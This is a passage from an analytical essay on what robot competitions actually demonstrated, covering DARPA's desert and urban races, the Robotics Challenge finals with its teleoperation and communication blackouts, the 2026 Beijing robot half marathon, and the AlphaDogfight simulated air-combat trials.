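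Stanley's win shows that a car could finish, and even come first, without people editing its route, though editing may still have helped. Whittaker had planned for Sandstorm to take seven hours, so it would have lost to Stanley by six minutes even if it had followed his plan perfectly. The plan therefore accounted for more than half of the 11-minute gap between the two cars.

Editing may also have improved reliability more than speed. Both Red Team vehicles finished, compared with three of the other 21. But the two vehicles also shared the team's sensors and software, so even this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the editors.

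The gap is also small enough to be chance. Suppose two cars are equally good, and each car's time varies independently from race to race along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The difference between their times then has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14 minutes, and the cars will finish at least 11 minutes apart in about 44% of races. The 10 minutes is an assumption, since nobody reran the race. But Stanley's time could easily have been different. Its log shows that its laser data stalled 17 times early in the race, which put imaginary obstacles on its map. As a result, it swerved sharply four times and once drove briefly onto the bank beside the road.

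Thrun and colleagues estimate that without its camera system, Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes, the same time as Sandstorm. This suggests that one component may have decided the race. Measuring the effect of the human editing would have required running the same vehicle over several unfamiliar routes, with and without the editing. Such a test would have changed one thing at a time, which is also the advantage that Stone's experiments with soccer robots had over his match results.

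### What the finishers did prove

The race was much better evidence that the vehicles could sense the road and control themselves at speed. A robot that only followed the waypoints was unlikely to finish. In Beer Bottle Pass, a winding mountain road with sheer drops, a bank of earth reached well into DARPA's corridor. Stanley drove an average of 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre line there, and Thrun and colleagues suspect that following the centre would have been fatal in many places.

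The length of the course also kept the false-pass rate low for this ability. Before the race, the Stanford team measured how far Stanley drove on average between failures that forced a person to take over. The distance was about 1 mile in December 2004 and 20 miles in July 2005. If such failures happen at random, the probability of finishing the course without one is:

P(finish) = e^(−132 / average distance between failures)

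This gives a car that fails every 20 miles on average about a 0.14% chance of finishing, or one in 700, and a car that fails every 418 miles a 73% chance. Stanley had driven its last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a failure, but that record is too short to establish its true average. A ten-mile race would have been a much weaker test, since the car that failed every 20 miles would have finished it 61% of the time.

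Space Daily reported a DARPA official's conclusion that autonomous vehicles could now cover long distances over difficult terrain fast enough to be "tactically relevant". That is fair as long as the vehicles have a route to follow. Thrun and colleagues, the winning team, called the race a milestone but added that their vehicle, Stanley, could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks.

### What the Urban Challenge added and left out

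In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock city, where the robots had to drive among moving vehicles. DARPA (2006) had announced that the contest would simulate military supply missions, and Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Urban Challenge* (2006) describes the task as driving 60 miles in under six hours while obeying traffic laws. The race took place on 3 November at a former air force base in Victorville, California. Eleven of the 89 teams that applied reached the final, and DARPA added 30 cars with professional drivers to the traffic.

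In DARPA's account of the qualifying rounds, the robots had to merge into two-way traffic, park between other cars and take their turn at four-way stops. At a roadblock, they had to make a U-turn and plan a new route. The desert file had made this kind of planning unnecessary.

DARPA also left teams much less time to plan or edit a route by hand. It gave the finalists a map of the road network two days before the race, but waited until five minutes before launch to give each team the list of checkpoints its car had to visit. Like Billingsley with the wall followers, DARPA changed the task instead of banning the shortcut.

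Six robots finished. Stanford's new car, Junior, crossed the line a minute before Carnegie Mellon's Boss, but officials also judged how well the robots had followed California's driving rules and gave Boss first place. Cornell's and MIT's cars collided at low speed when they tried to share a lane.

The map still supplied some information that a driver would normally get by looking. According to AutomationDirect, an industrial controls company, it included the positions of stop signs and parking spaces, as well as lane widths and speed limits. A robot could therefore stop in the right place without being able to recognise a stop sign.

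Accounts differ on whether the robots also had to deal with pedestrians and traffic lights. DARPA's description of the event covers traffic, intersections, parking and roadblocks in some detail but mentions neither. The Nuit Blanche blog post *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) lists headings from DARPA's technical evaluation criteria. Those for basic navigation and basic traffic include stop lines, queueing and precedence at intersections, but not pedestrians or traffic lights. Judging by DARPA's documents, the test probably included neither. Finishing in 2007 was therefore no evidence that a car could notice a child stepping off the pavement or stop at a red light, as driverless taxis later had to do.

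## Remote operators and tasks known in advance: the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots held from 2012 to 2015, let people direct the robots remotely throughout a run, whereas teams in DARPA's desert races could not steer or advise their vehicles after the start.

DARPA started the contest because of the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, when a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors. Radiation made it dangerous for people to inspect the damage, and the robots that went in instead achieved little, according to *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, 2018), a collection of reports by the organisers and teams. A South Korean team, KAIST, won the finals in June 2015 with a humanoid robot called DRC-HUBO+. The robot completed all eight tasks, but like most of the others it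 depended on human operators to recognise the objects it had to use.

### Eight tasks in an hour

In the first round, in June 2013, teams wrote software to control a simulated robot. Under DARPA's *VRC Rules*, the best teams became eligible for a real one. At the trials in Florida that December, 16 teams had half an hour for each task, and their robots drew power through a cable. Only 13 teams scored at all, and only three earned more than half the points, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*.

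For the finals in Pomona, California, DARPA removed the cables and gave each robot an hour for the whole course. Sofge (2015) pointed out in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was a Bust* that the tasks were easier than the ones DARPA had first announced. The table compares the two lists.

| Announced in 2012 | Set in the 2015 finals |
|---|---|
| Get into a vehicle and drive it | Start in the driving position and drive past two sets of barriers |
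| Get out and cross rubble | Get out and reach a marked area nearby |
| Clear obstacles from a doorway | Cross a strip of loose debris or a strip of tilted concrete blocks |
| Open the door and go in | Open the door and go in |
| Find a leaking pipe and close its valve | Turn the only valve on the course through a full circle |
| Reconnect a hose or cable | Surprise task: pull down a lever (first day) or move a magnetic plug to another socket (second day) |
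| Climb a ladder | Climb four stairs |
| Break through a concrete wall with a tool | Cut a 20-centimetre circle out of plasterboard |

Each task was worth one point. Teams had two runs on successive days, and only the better one counted. Ties went to the faster team. If a robot fell or got stuck, team members could go onto the course and set it upright, but the team lost at least ten minutes. The judges did not score style, and at least one robot earned the point for getting out of its vehicle by falling out.

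Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. KAIST took 44 minutes and 28 seconds, the Florida research institute IHMC took 50:26, and Carnegie Mellon University's Tartan Rescue took 55:15. Four more teams scored seven points, and four scored none.

### How operators and software shared the work

Atkeson, Babu and colleagues gathered written accounts from many of the teams afterwards to learn how much the robots had done by themselves. They reported in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that no robot was fully remote-controlled or fully autonomous, even within a single task. The top teams divided the work in similar ways. An operator marked an object in the robot's camera image or laser scan, software worked out its exact position and size, and the robot carried out a plan that programmers had written for that task. Software also kept the robot balanced and planned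 its footsteps, which the operator could correct.

KAIST's method for the valve shows the steps in more detail:

1. The robot photographed the scene and scanned it with a laser.
2. An operator marked the part of the picture that contained the valve.
3. Software selected the laser points in that area, fitted a circle to the rim and looked for evenly spaced spokes. This gave the valve's position, tilt and size.
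4. The robot moved to a position that the team had calculated in advance as the best one for reaching a valve.
5. It reached out, used a force sensor in its wrist to check that it had touched the valve, and turned it by one of three prepared methods.

*No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes how the joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon (WPI-CMU) located the valve and the drill. The operator drew a line over the object with a mouse, and software did the rest.

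The second step is easy for a person but was hard for a robot in 2015. KAIST's engineers had prepared object-recognition software, but they wanted perception that was guaranteed to work and decided that only a human could provide it. The robot could also drive autonomously, but only slowly, so an operator steered using live video with the predicted path of the wheels drawn on top. IHMC's operator steered with the arrow keys on a keyboard.

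Teleoperation can produce a false pass. A robot that could not recognise valves could still earn the point for turning one if its operator, in a garage about a quarter of a mile away, marked the valve for it. A spectator who watched the robot walk up to the valve and turn it might wrongly conclude that it could recognise valves. A pass was therefore almost no evidence that the robot could recognise the valve unaided, but it was much better evidence about the steps that no operator could easily do for the robot, such as keeping its balance.

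The same problem affected the surprise task, which DARPA kept secret until the day of the run. This task came closest to Chollet's requirement that neither a system nor its developer should have met the situation before. WPI-CMU's operators completed it by directly controlling the robot's movements. KAIST's operators used a joystick to set a series of arm positions in a three-dimensional model of the scene. The task therefore tested whether a person could work out what to do with a lever or a plug, and whether the controls were flexible enough to let the robot do it.

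In IHMC's second-day run, the robot moved for 17 minutes and 49 seconds and stood still for 32 minutes and 37 seconds, or 65% of the run. During most of the pauses, an operator was assessing the scene, deciding what to do and entering a plan, or waiting for data. The robot stood still for more than eight and a half minutes during the wall-cutting task alone. It had no pauses during the driving task because the operator steered continuously.

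### Blackouts, and a link that stayed on

DARPA wanted to favour robots that could work without constant instructions, so it restricted communication during the four tasks that were notionally indoors: the valve, the wall, the surprise and the rubble. For the other tasks, the robot could send its operators about 300 megabits per second without interruption. Indoors, this link opened for one second at a time and then cut out for up to 30 seconds. The blackouts became shorter during the run and ended after about 45 minutes, so that teams relying on simple remote control could still score some points.

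A second link stayed on in both directions at 9,600 bits per second, which was too slow for video but fast enough for commands. KAIST also used it for photographs, which the team shrank and compressed until each took about four seconds to send.

The restrictions mostly delayed information instead of withholding it. A one-second burst could carry up to 300 megabits. Even if a 30-second blackout followed every burst, the average rate would be 300 / 31, or about 9.7 megabits per second, a thousand times the capacity of the slow link. An operator who waited half a minute could get a detailed view of the scene, choose the next action and send the command at once.

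Teams also adapted to the pattern of interruptions. According to *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, an account by IWL, which supplied the network equipment, some teams compressed a complete set of images and scans so that it could be sent in a third of a second. They sent three sets every second so that at least one would arrive whole whenever the link opened. Others sent small test messages to detect an opening, then used the slow link to tell the robot to transmit. Teams knew the general form of the blackouts but not their timing. They engineered their network code narrowly for that form, and a radio signal in a damaged building might fade or disappear in quite different ways.

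The limits still had some effect. KAIST finished before the blackouts were due to end, and IHMC completed the indoor tasks 43 minutes and 41 seconds into its run, according to its times for each task, so neither team needed the uninterrupted quarter of an hour at the end. IWL also noticed that the more successful robots tended to use the least data, and took this as a sign that they were more autonomous. But the company gives no figures, and a practised operator who needed fewer pictures would have produced the same pattern.

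Unplanned link failures also showed how much the robots depended on people. On the second day, WPI-CMU lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, where the connection should have been at full strength. The team had not programmed the robot to start the task by itself. Atkeson and colleagues understand that Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, lost its connection while driving and crashed the car. They think it could easily have stopped, or even driven the whole course, autonomously. Both robots might have done more on their own if their teams had expected to need that autonomy.

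### Fragile plans and operator errors

Most teams had only one plan for each task in the robot's "plan library", the set of stored procedures its software could choose from. They knew what kind of door handle, valve and vehicle to expect, so they had little reason to write alternatives. Atkeson and colleagues say CHIMP was an exception and had a much richer library.

IHMC's Matt Johnson recalled in Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects* that the teams had also been told which drill they would use and what the target on the wall would look like. KAIST's software used a stored model of the drill to find its switch. At the finals, a drill bit slightly longer than the one KAIST had practised with caused problems, though a person who can use a drill would hardly notice the difference. WPI-CMU had to adjust settings that had worked reliably on its replica of the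 course. The Japanese team AIST-NEDO's robot fell coming off the rough terrain after a 4-centimetre error in estimating the height of the ground. These failures are good evidence that the skills were narrow, because the conditions changed so little.

Some of KAIST's preparation was broader than the course required. Its valve software did not need to know the size of the wheel, and the team had planned for valves at different heights and with different numbers of spokes. Its robot could open pull doors in 108 seconds and push doors in 62. The finals included only one valve and one push door, so nobody watching could distinguish KAIST's more general methods from a plan that worked only for those two objects.

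Atkeson and colleagues describe a level of autonomy that critics could reasonably have expected but that no robot in the finals reached. An operator would give an instruction such as "Turn valve 204 counterclockwise 360deg". The robot would find valve 204 on a map of the building, go to it, choose a method from a library covering many types of valve, and adapt that method to valve 204.

Operators also caused many of the failures. Each of the top six teams reported at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a failed task, or a long delay such as a reset. On the first day, IHMC's robot fell on the rough terrain after an operator commanded a bad step that other observers had also thought was safe. The control software could warn about steps that were out of reach. It could also block risky steps automatically, but operators had disabled this feature because they found it too cautious.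 IHMC's engineers blamed the walking software and the display as well as the operator.

Errors like these also make failures hard to interpret. The robot might have crossed the blocks with a better instruction, in which case its fall doesn't show that it lacked the walking ability. The WPI-CMU team moved its robot slowly to give the operators time to think, and its software froze the robot when it detected a force that might push it over. The team scored 14 of 16 possible points over the two days without a fall or a reset.

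The reports are limited as evidence because teams volunteered them and described their own mistakes. Atkeson and his co-authors had themselves competed as WPI-CMU, and they wrote partly to settle a dispute with Tartan Rescue about whether haste had caused CHIMP's fall. But a team has little reason to invent an operator error, so the finding about the top six is more convincing than a team's explanation of why its own approach worked.

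### Wheels, flat floors and a choice of rubble

DRC-HUBO+ could walk on two legs, but it also had wheels at its knees. On flat ground it knelt and rolled, which was faster and gave it a much wider base, so it was less likely to fall over while using its arms. It stood up to climb the stairs. Several other successful robots also combined legs with wheels or tracks.

In the rubble task, teams could choose the surface that suited their robot. One path consisted of concrete blocks tilted at 13 degrees in alternating directions. The other was a flat floor with eight loose objects on it, including pipes, pieces of wood and sections of aluminium truss. DARPA laid out these objects the same way for every team. Teams with wheeled or tracked robots chose the debris, and all the teams with two-legged robots that got that far chose the blocks. Most wheeled and tracked robots could push through the debris,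 which the organisers later described as fairly easy to "bulldoze". DRC-HUBO+ could push with a force of 380 newtons, roughly the weight of 39 kilograms.

Two robots, NimbRo Rescue's Momaro and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's RoboSimian, scored seven points without attempting the concrete blocks or the stairs. Designers had recommended tracked and four-legged robots partly because they expected them to cope better with rough ground. A spectator who knew only the scores might have thought the finals confirmed this advantage. The organisers think heavier debris might have changed the results in favour of the walking robots.

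Teams could also adapt the vehicle. They had five minutes before each run to add parts without tools, and many attached knobs to the steering wheel or steps to the side. WPI-CMU's robot did not fit behind the wheel, so the team extended the accelerator pedal to let it drive from the passenger seat. The team also added wooden blocks to hold the robot in position, a bar for it to lean on and a step for getting out. In a real emergency, a responder would have to reach the vehicle to fit these parts, and might then be able to drive it.

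Wheels are a reasonable choice for flat floors, which many industrial buildings have. The engineering defence of Moonlight Flash's sensors in the 1979 maze applies here too, because a robot that can switch between rolling and walking would be useful on many other courses. That defence is weaker for a step built to fit one model of vehicle. The choice of rubble was a separate problem, because two teams could earn the same point with different abilities.

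### Was the challenge a "bust"?

Sofge, who covered the finals for Popular Science, called the event a failure "on its own terms". He complained that only the door task was unchanged from the 2012 plan, and that most robots moved slowly and fell often. In informal tests by the organisers, an ordinary adult completed the course in about two minutes, more than 20 times faster than the winner.

DARPA also became more lenient about falls. In 2014, it announced that robots would have to get up without assistance and that people could not intervene. By the finals, the only penalty for a fall was lost time. Sofge accepted that this penalty roughly represented a rescue team sending in a spare robot, but he pointed out that some teams would have needed several spares. Robots fell 26 times in the official runs, and only CHIMP got up and continued without help.

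In the event's defense, DARPA had never asked for robots that worked alone. Its main technical goal was to develop "human-supervised ground robots", and it described the earlier trials as a test of operator control as well as hardware and software. Johnson argued that human supervision also made robots more reliable. He suspected that teams whose robots missed the target on the wall had relied on an automatic cutting routine, while IHMC's operator could see that the robot was slightly off and adjust the cut. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) found that balancing the abilities of operator and robot was one of the features associated with better performance.

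This answers anyone who expected full autonomy, but the teams only partly met the programme's own goals. Gill Pratt, who ran the programme, had wanted teams to stop controlling individual joints and instead give instructions at the level of whole tasks, with advanced perception and little human guidance, according to Robohub's *DARPA announces new challenges, teams and research goals for the DRC's finale*. Teams managed some task-level control, since an operator could mark a valve and let software plan the arm movements, but they made less progress on perception. Spenko and colleagues describe the autonomy as relatively modest and give several reasons related to the contest's design: the blackouts were predictable, teams could have any number of operators, and there were few enough tasks to practise each one directly.

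Even if the tasks were easier, as critics said, teams could still have made real progress. Between the trials and the finals, IHMC became about twice as fast at comparable tasks, and its robot no longer used a power cable or safety rope. Sofge himself compared the event to the failed desert race of 2004 and wanted DARPA to hold a harder sequel in which every robot would have to fall and get up. What the 2015 results established does not depend on how long practical use took to follow.

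### What the scores are evidence of

The scores measured whole teams, including their operators, more than they measured robots. Seven teams used nearly identical versions of Atlas, a humanoid built by Boston Dynamics, and scored 8, 7, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 0. With such similar bodies, most of the difference must have come from software, operators, repairs and luck. News coverage that credited "the robot" with a score left out most of the reasons why these teams' scores differed.

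The finals support the claim that a trained crew could use a humanoid robot, without a power cable and over a poor connection, to drive, turn a valve, use a power tool and climb stairs within an hour. Three crews did this on a course they had not seen until they arrived, although they knew nearly all the tasks in advance. A robot that could not control its balance and movements well would be very unlikely to complete such a run. The crews had practised for months, so the results are weak evidence of whether firefighters could operate the same machines after a short course.

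The results offer less support for claims about reliability, because counting only the better of two runs is generous. A team that completes the whole course in half of its attempts has a 75% chance (1 − 0.5²) of doing so at least once in two. The organisers admitted that chance had played a significant part and that ten or more runs would have given firmer results, but estimated that this would have extended the event from two days to two weeks.

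The people who built the robots did not claim they were ready for a real disaster. Atkeson and colleagues argued that a rescue robot is useless if people have to rescue it. Among the teams that attempted every task, they thought only Tartan Rescue and WPI-CMU might have got through both days without human help on the course. That list includes their own team but not KAIST, the winner. They also said that none of the robots, including theirs, could have coped with the actual site at Fukushima.

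## A prepared environment: the Beijing half marathon and simulated air combat

In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, human operators did the parts of each task that the robots could not. Organisers can achieve much the same effect by preparing the surroundings to remove the hard part of a task. A lift, for example, can carry passengers without detecting or avoiding anyone, because its shaft keeps people out of its path. Such preparation is often good engineering, and railways and factories depend on it. A robot's success in a prepared place is good evidence that it would succeed in other places prepared in the same way, but weak evidence that it would succeed on an ordinary street.

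The formula for false passes shows how much evidence is lost when organisers clear the street. Suppose one robot runs well enough to finish a road race 90% of the time, but gets through a crowd without hitting anyone only 5% of the time. On a crowded street it would succeed in 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%, of its attempts. Another robot runs equally well and avoids people 95% of the time, so it would succeed in 85.5%. The second robot is therefore 19 times as likely to pass on the crowded street, a likelihood ratio of 19. On a cleared street both robots finish 90% of the time, so the ratio is 1 and spectators learn nothing from a pass about whether the robot can avoid people.

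### A half marathon in a separate lane

On 19 April 2026, a humanoid robot called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, won the robot race at the Beijing E-Town Half Marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo had set the human record of 57:20 in Lisbon a month earlier. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026), which translates the robot's name as "Flash", reports that the 2025 winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2:40:42 and that only six of 20 teams finished that year. In 12 months the winning average speed rose from 7.9 to 25.1 kilometres per hour, and the number of teams grew to more than 100.

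The robots followed the same route as thousands of human runners but had their own lane, so they didn't have to navigate a crowd. According to Scientific American, the teams had also rehearsed the course, and support crews followed the robots along it. Brooks objected that the route was mapped in advance, whereas people "just do a marathon". His objection is a little unfair, since human runners also race on closed roads along a marked route, though they run in a pack and without a crew following each of them in case they fall.

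Lightning crashed into a barricade near the end of the race and fell, and people helped it up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). A fixed barrier on a rehearsed route is an easy obstacle, so the crash is a reason to doubt that the robot could have coped with moving obstacles.

### How the 1.2 multiplier decided the winner

About 40% of the robots navigated autonomously, and people steered the others by remote control. Lightning was autonomous, but it was not the first robot to finish. Another Honor robot, under remote control, crossed the line in 48:19, as the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) notes. The organisers multiplied the times of all remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which gave:

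48 min 19 s = 2,899 s

2,899 s × 1.2 = 3,479 s, or about 57 min 59 s

This put the first finisher more than seven minutes behind Lightning and also behind two other autonomous Honor robots, which took about 51 and 53 minutes. Any multiplier above 1.044 would have made Lightning the winner.

Liang Liang of the Chinese Institute of Electronics told Xinhua that the multiplier was meant to encourage research into autonomous navigation, which humanoid robots will need in daily life. It gave teams a reason to do without a human driver but did not make the course harder to navigate. Billingsley, by contrast, had made wall following useless in 1980 by changing the maze.

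Honor entered the same model of robot in both categories, so the two times give a rough idea of how hard the navigation was. The autonomous robot was only 2 minutes and 7 seconds (4.4%) slower, even though it fell. If navigation had been a serious difficulty, the gap would probably have been much larger, though one pair of robots is not conclusive because the human driver may have lost time too.

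### A body built for running

Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, considers the race mainly a demonstration of hardware. He told Scientific American that motors could already manage short runs but overheat over long distances. Honor cooled its motors by circulating liquid past them, using a system it had adapted from its phones.

Ding also explained why the fastest robots had light lower legs and large motors at the hips and knees. A runner loses energy every time a foot hits the ground, and loses more if the shin and foot are heavy. The robots' upper bodies were lean, with arms just big enough to help with balance. Lightning's legs were about 95 centimetres long, and Honor engineer Du Xiaodi told the Associated Press that the company had modelled the robot on outstanding human athletes.

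Du expects the cooling system and the sturdier structure to be useful in industry. He works for the manufacturer, but the claim is plausible because any robot doing heavy work has to get rid of heat. The small arms and very long legs are more specialized, since they suit a runner better than a robot that has to lift boxes.

Alan Fern of Oregon State University saw no scientific advance in how the robots ran, and attributed the improvement since 2025 to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". He accepted that the robots without drivers were autonomous for this task, but called their autonomy specialised, like that of a car that can only stay in its lane. He would have been more interested in a robot that could get through an unfamiliar, crowded market without hitting anyone.

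Jonathan Hurst, who worked with Fern to build a two-legged robot called Cassie, was more enthusiastic. He compared the critics to people who complained that the first cars could not fly. Cassie ran 5 kilometres outdoors in 2021, and Hurst believes it was the first two-legged robot to do so with a running gait learned by reinforcement learning. Few people noticed at the time, but teams around the world can now reproduce the method at a fraction of the cost. Hurst thinks the race shows that the field is now large enough to start on the hard problems.

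Fern and Hurst stand to gain if the Beijing half marathon involved no new science, because part of the credit would then go to Cassie. But Hurst's company, Agility Robotics, has spent much of the past two years getting one humanoid to work safely in a warehouse, which is some evidence that being able to run does not quickly lead to moving safely around people.

Ding's claim that hardware is no longer the limit goes beyond what the race showed. The robots had to run 21 kilometres but did not have to pick anything up, so their times are not evidence of how well robot hands work.

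### Faster sprints in August

Robots broke more human records at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. A version of Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds on 25 August, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) reports that Lightning ran the 100 metres in 8.94 seconds on the same day, and that Tiangong Ultra also won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds. The 2025 winner of the 400 metres took 88 seconds.

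Honor lengthened its robot's legs by another 10 centimetres, to 1.05 metres, before the Games. *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) called the event a spectacle that "skips everything that is hard". This description fits the sprints better than the whole programme, which also included household tasks and emergency response.

The organisers had put a padded barrier just past the finish of the 100 metres, so the teams did not have to work out how to stop their robots at full speed. Tiangong Ultra averaged 41 kilometres per hour in its record run, then hit the barrier after the clock had stopped and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the run a significant milestone because balance, control and impacts all become harder to manage at speed. But he thought the fall raised more meaningful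 questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

### Did Beijing meet the researchers' milestone?

In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers took part in a survey about future AI progress, and some forecast when a robot would outrun the fastest people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the full wording in an appendix. The AI would have to "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets" while "using a bipedal robot body". The survey counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

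The forecast year appears in the paper only as an unnumbered dot on a chart. But according to the text, all but six of the survey's 39 tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, and the race is not one of the six. The researchers therefore gave it at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2033. The Beijing race took place two and a half years after the survey.

The table compares the wording with what happened.

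| Survey wording | Beijing, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| "the fastest human runners" | Lightning beat the world record by 6 min 54 s, but the record holder was not in the race. The fastest man on the route that day took 1:07:47 |
| "a 5 kilometer race" | The race was 21.1 km. Lightning's average speed would cover 5 km in 11 min 57 s |
| "through city streets" | The route used roads in a Beijing development zone, with a separate lane for robots |
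| "using a bipedal robot body" | Lightning has two legs. People helped it up after a fall |

No person has run 5 kilometres in under 12 minutes, so Lightning was fast enough, and it kept up that speed for four times the required distance. A strict judge could say that the milestone remains open until a robot races the best human runners over 5 kilometres, but few people would now expect the robot to lose.

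The help that Lightning's handlers gave it after its fall is a better objection. All seven tasks that the researchers added to the survey in 2023, such as wiring a house, rule out further human input. The older running task has no such condition, so its wording does not exclude the handlers' help.

Grace and colleagues do not explain why their question mentions city streets, so it is unclear whether the Beijing race met their intention. The result qualifies if they meant an ordinary road race, since people also run those on closed roads. But if they wanted a robot that could cope with traffic, kerbs and pedestrians, the separate lane removed most of what they wanted to test, and the race did not refute forecasters who read the question that way.

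The definition of "feasible" also makes the forecast hard to score. If Honor needed less than a year to develop Lightning, the milestone was already feasible in 2025, perhaps around when the best robot in Beijing took 2 hours and 40 minutes to finish. Either way, the forecast was probably too late, at least for running speed.

Ding said that people wrongly think running a fast half marathon is harder for a robot than folding laundry. The survey suggests that AI researchers made a similar mistake. The chart lists the tasks roughly from soonest to latest and places folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee several places before the 5-kilometre race.

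### What the fighter program was given

Developers can prepare much more thoroughly for a simulation than for a road, because a simulation contains only what somebody has programmed into it. In August 2020, DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight programs flew simulated F-16 fighters in one-on-one gun battles. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that a program from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the others and then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

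The Lockheed Martin team, which came second, reported in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) that each program received its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor errors. Each program also received the amount of damage its opponent could still take, and could adjust its controls 50 times per simulated second. In a real fight, a pilot has to find the other aircraft by eye or with imperfect sensors and can lose sight of it. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), an account by the laboratory that built the simulator, lists the programs' "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features.

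Banger had much of the same information. He wore a virtual reality headset, and the laboratory had worked with pilots on a display of the opponent's distance, altitude and closing speed. But he had to read the display while flying, whereas the program received the numbers directly. GTRI, a Georgia Tech research institute that entered one of the losing programs, pointed out that fighter pilots do not usually train in virtual reality and that the result might have been different in a familiar setting.

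The guns were also simplified. The aircraft did not fire bullets, which take time to arrive and force a real pilot to aim ahead of a moving target. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the rate was:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

This comes to 0.2 at 2,500 feet and 0.8 at 1,000 feet, so a close shot did four times as much damage per second. The cone was 2 degrees wide, so at 1,000 feet the nose had to point within about 17 feet of the target's centre, which is much easier to do with exact coordinates than by eye.

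### Why head-on attacks won

Heron's program turned straight towards its opponent at the start of each fight, fired as they approached each other and veered away at the last moment. It sometimes passed within 100 feet of the other aircraft, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American news organisation. In training, US pilots are normally not allowed to approach each other head-on or come closer than 500 feet. These limits prevent collisions, but keeping a distance is also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very short range may fly into the debris.

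The simulator gave the program little incentive to avoid either danger. Under the rules Pope and colleagues describe, an aircraft could lose only by taking too much gunfire or dropping below 1,000 feet. Heron's program had learned by trial and error over thousands of simulated fights, and these rules did not penalize near misses.

Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade the attacks, but he never got to fire. In the fifth fight, he survived the first passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane in which the two aircraft were turning, though the program still won.

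Lockheed Martin's program also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one company's software. The program switched between three separately trained sets of behaviour. One tried to get behind the opponent and stay there, as pilots learn to do, and the other two attacked from any direction, including head-on. The software that chose between them learned from a reward that closely resembled the simulator's damage formula. Both companies' programs had to be very good at what the simulator scored, and Heron's beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4 in the final.

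The Lockheed Martin team also found that moving the same program to another type of graphics processor could turn a win into a loss. The outputs differed by only about one part in a million, which the team thought was due to rounding, but over thousands of control steps this could be enough to change the result. So even a simulator does not give exactly repeatable results, and five fights are a small sample. This does not mean that the program fought badly on the second processor, since any close fight may depend on tiny details. A program that won only 55% of its fights against Banger would still have a 5% chance of winning all five.

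A member of the GTRI team thought the head-on attack showed how much the program had learned on its own, since the shots are difficult and pilots do not usually take them. An uncrewed aircraft could also accept risks that a pilot would refuse, although it would still be lost in a collision. Justin Mock, who commentated on the event for DARPA, credited the program with "superhuman aiming ability". He also told viewers that it worked "in this limited area, in this specific scenario", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

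David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director, said in a speech opening the competition that its tools were ready for weapons designers to use. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, was more cautious. He told Fortune (2020) that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone.

### What flights in a real F-16 added

DARPA had planned from the start to move from simulation to real aircraft. The trials prepared for its Air Combat Evolution programme, which aims to have software handle tasks such as dogfighting while a pilot makes the larger decisions. In December 2022, AI software from that programme flew a real F-16 for the first time, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The aircraft, the X-62A, was an F-16 modified for testing new control software.

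The X-62A made 21 test flights up to September 2023. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that engineers reprogrammed the AI almost daily and had changed more than 100,000 lines of code by the end. That is nearly 5,000 lines per flight, which suggests that the programs still needed a lot of work after succeeding in a simulator. But Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, describes the changes as "flight-critical software". Some of them may have concerned safety or the aircraft itself, so the figure does not measure how badly the simulator had prepared the programs.

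In September 2023, the AI-controlled X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take over, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. TweakReviews reports that they never had to, and that the tests progressed from defensive to offensive manoeuvres and then to nose-to-nose encounters.

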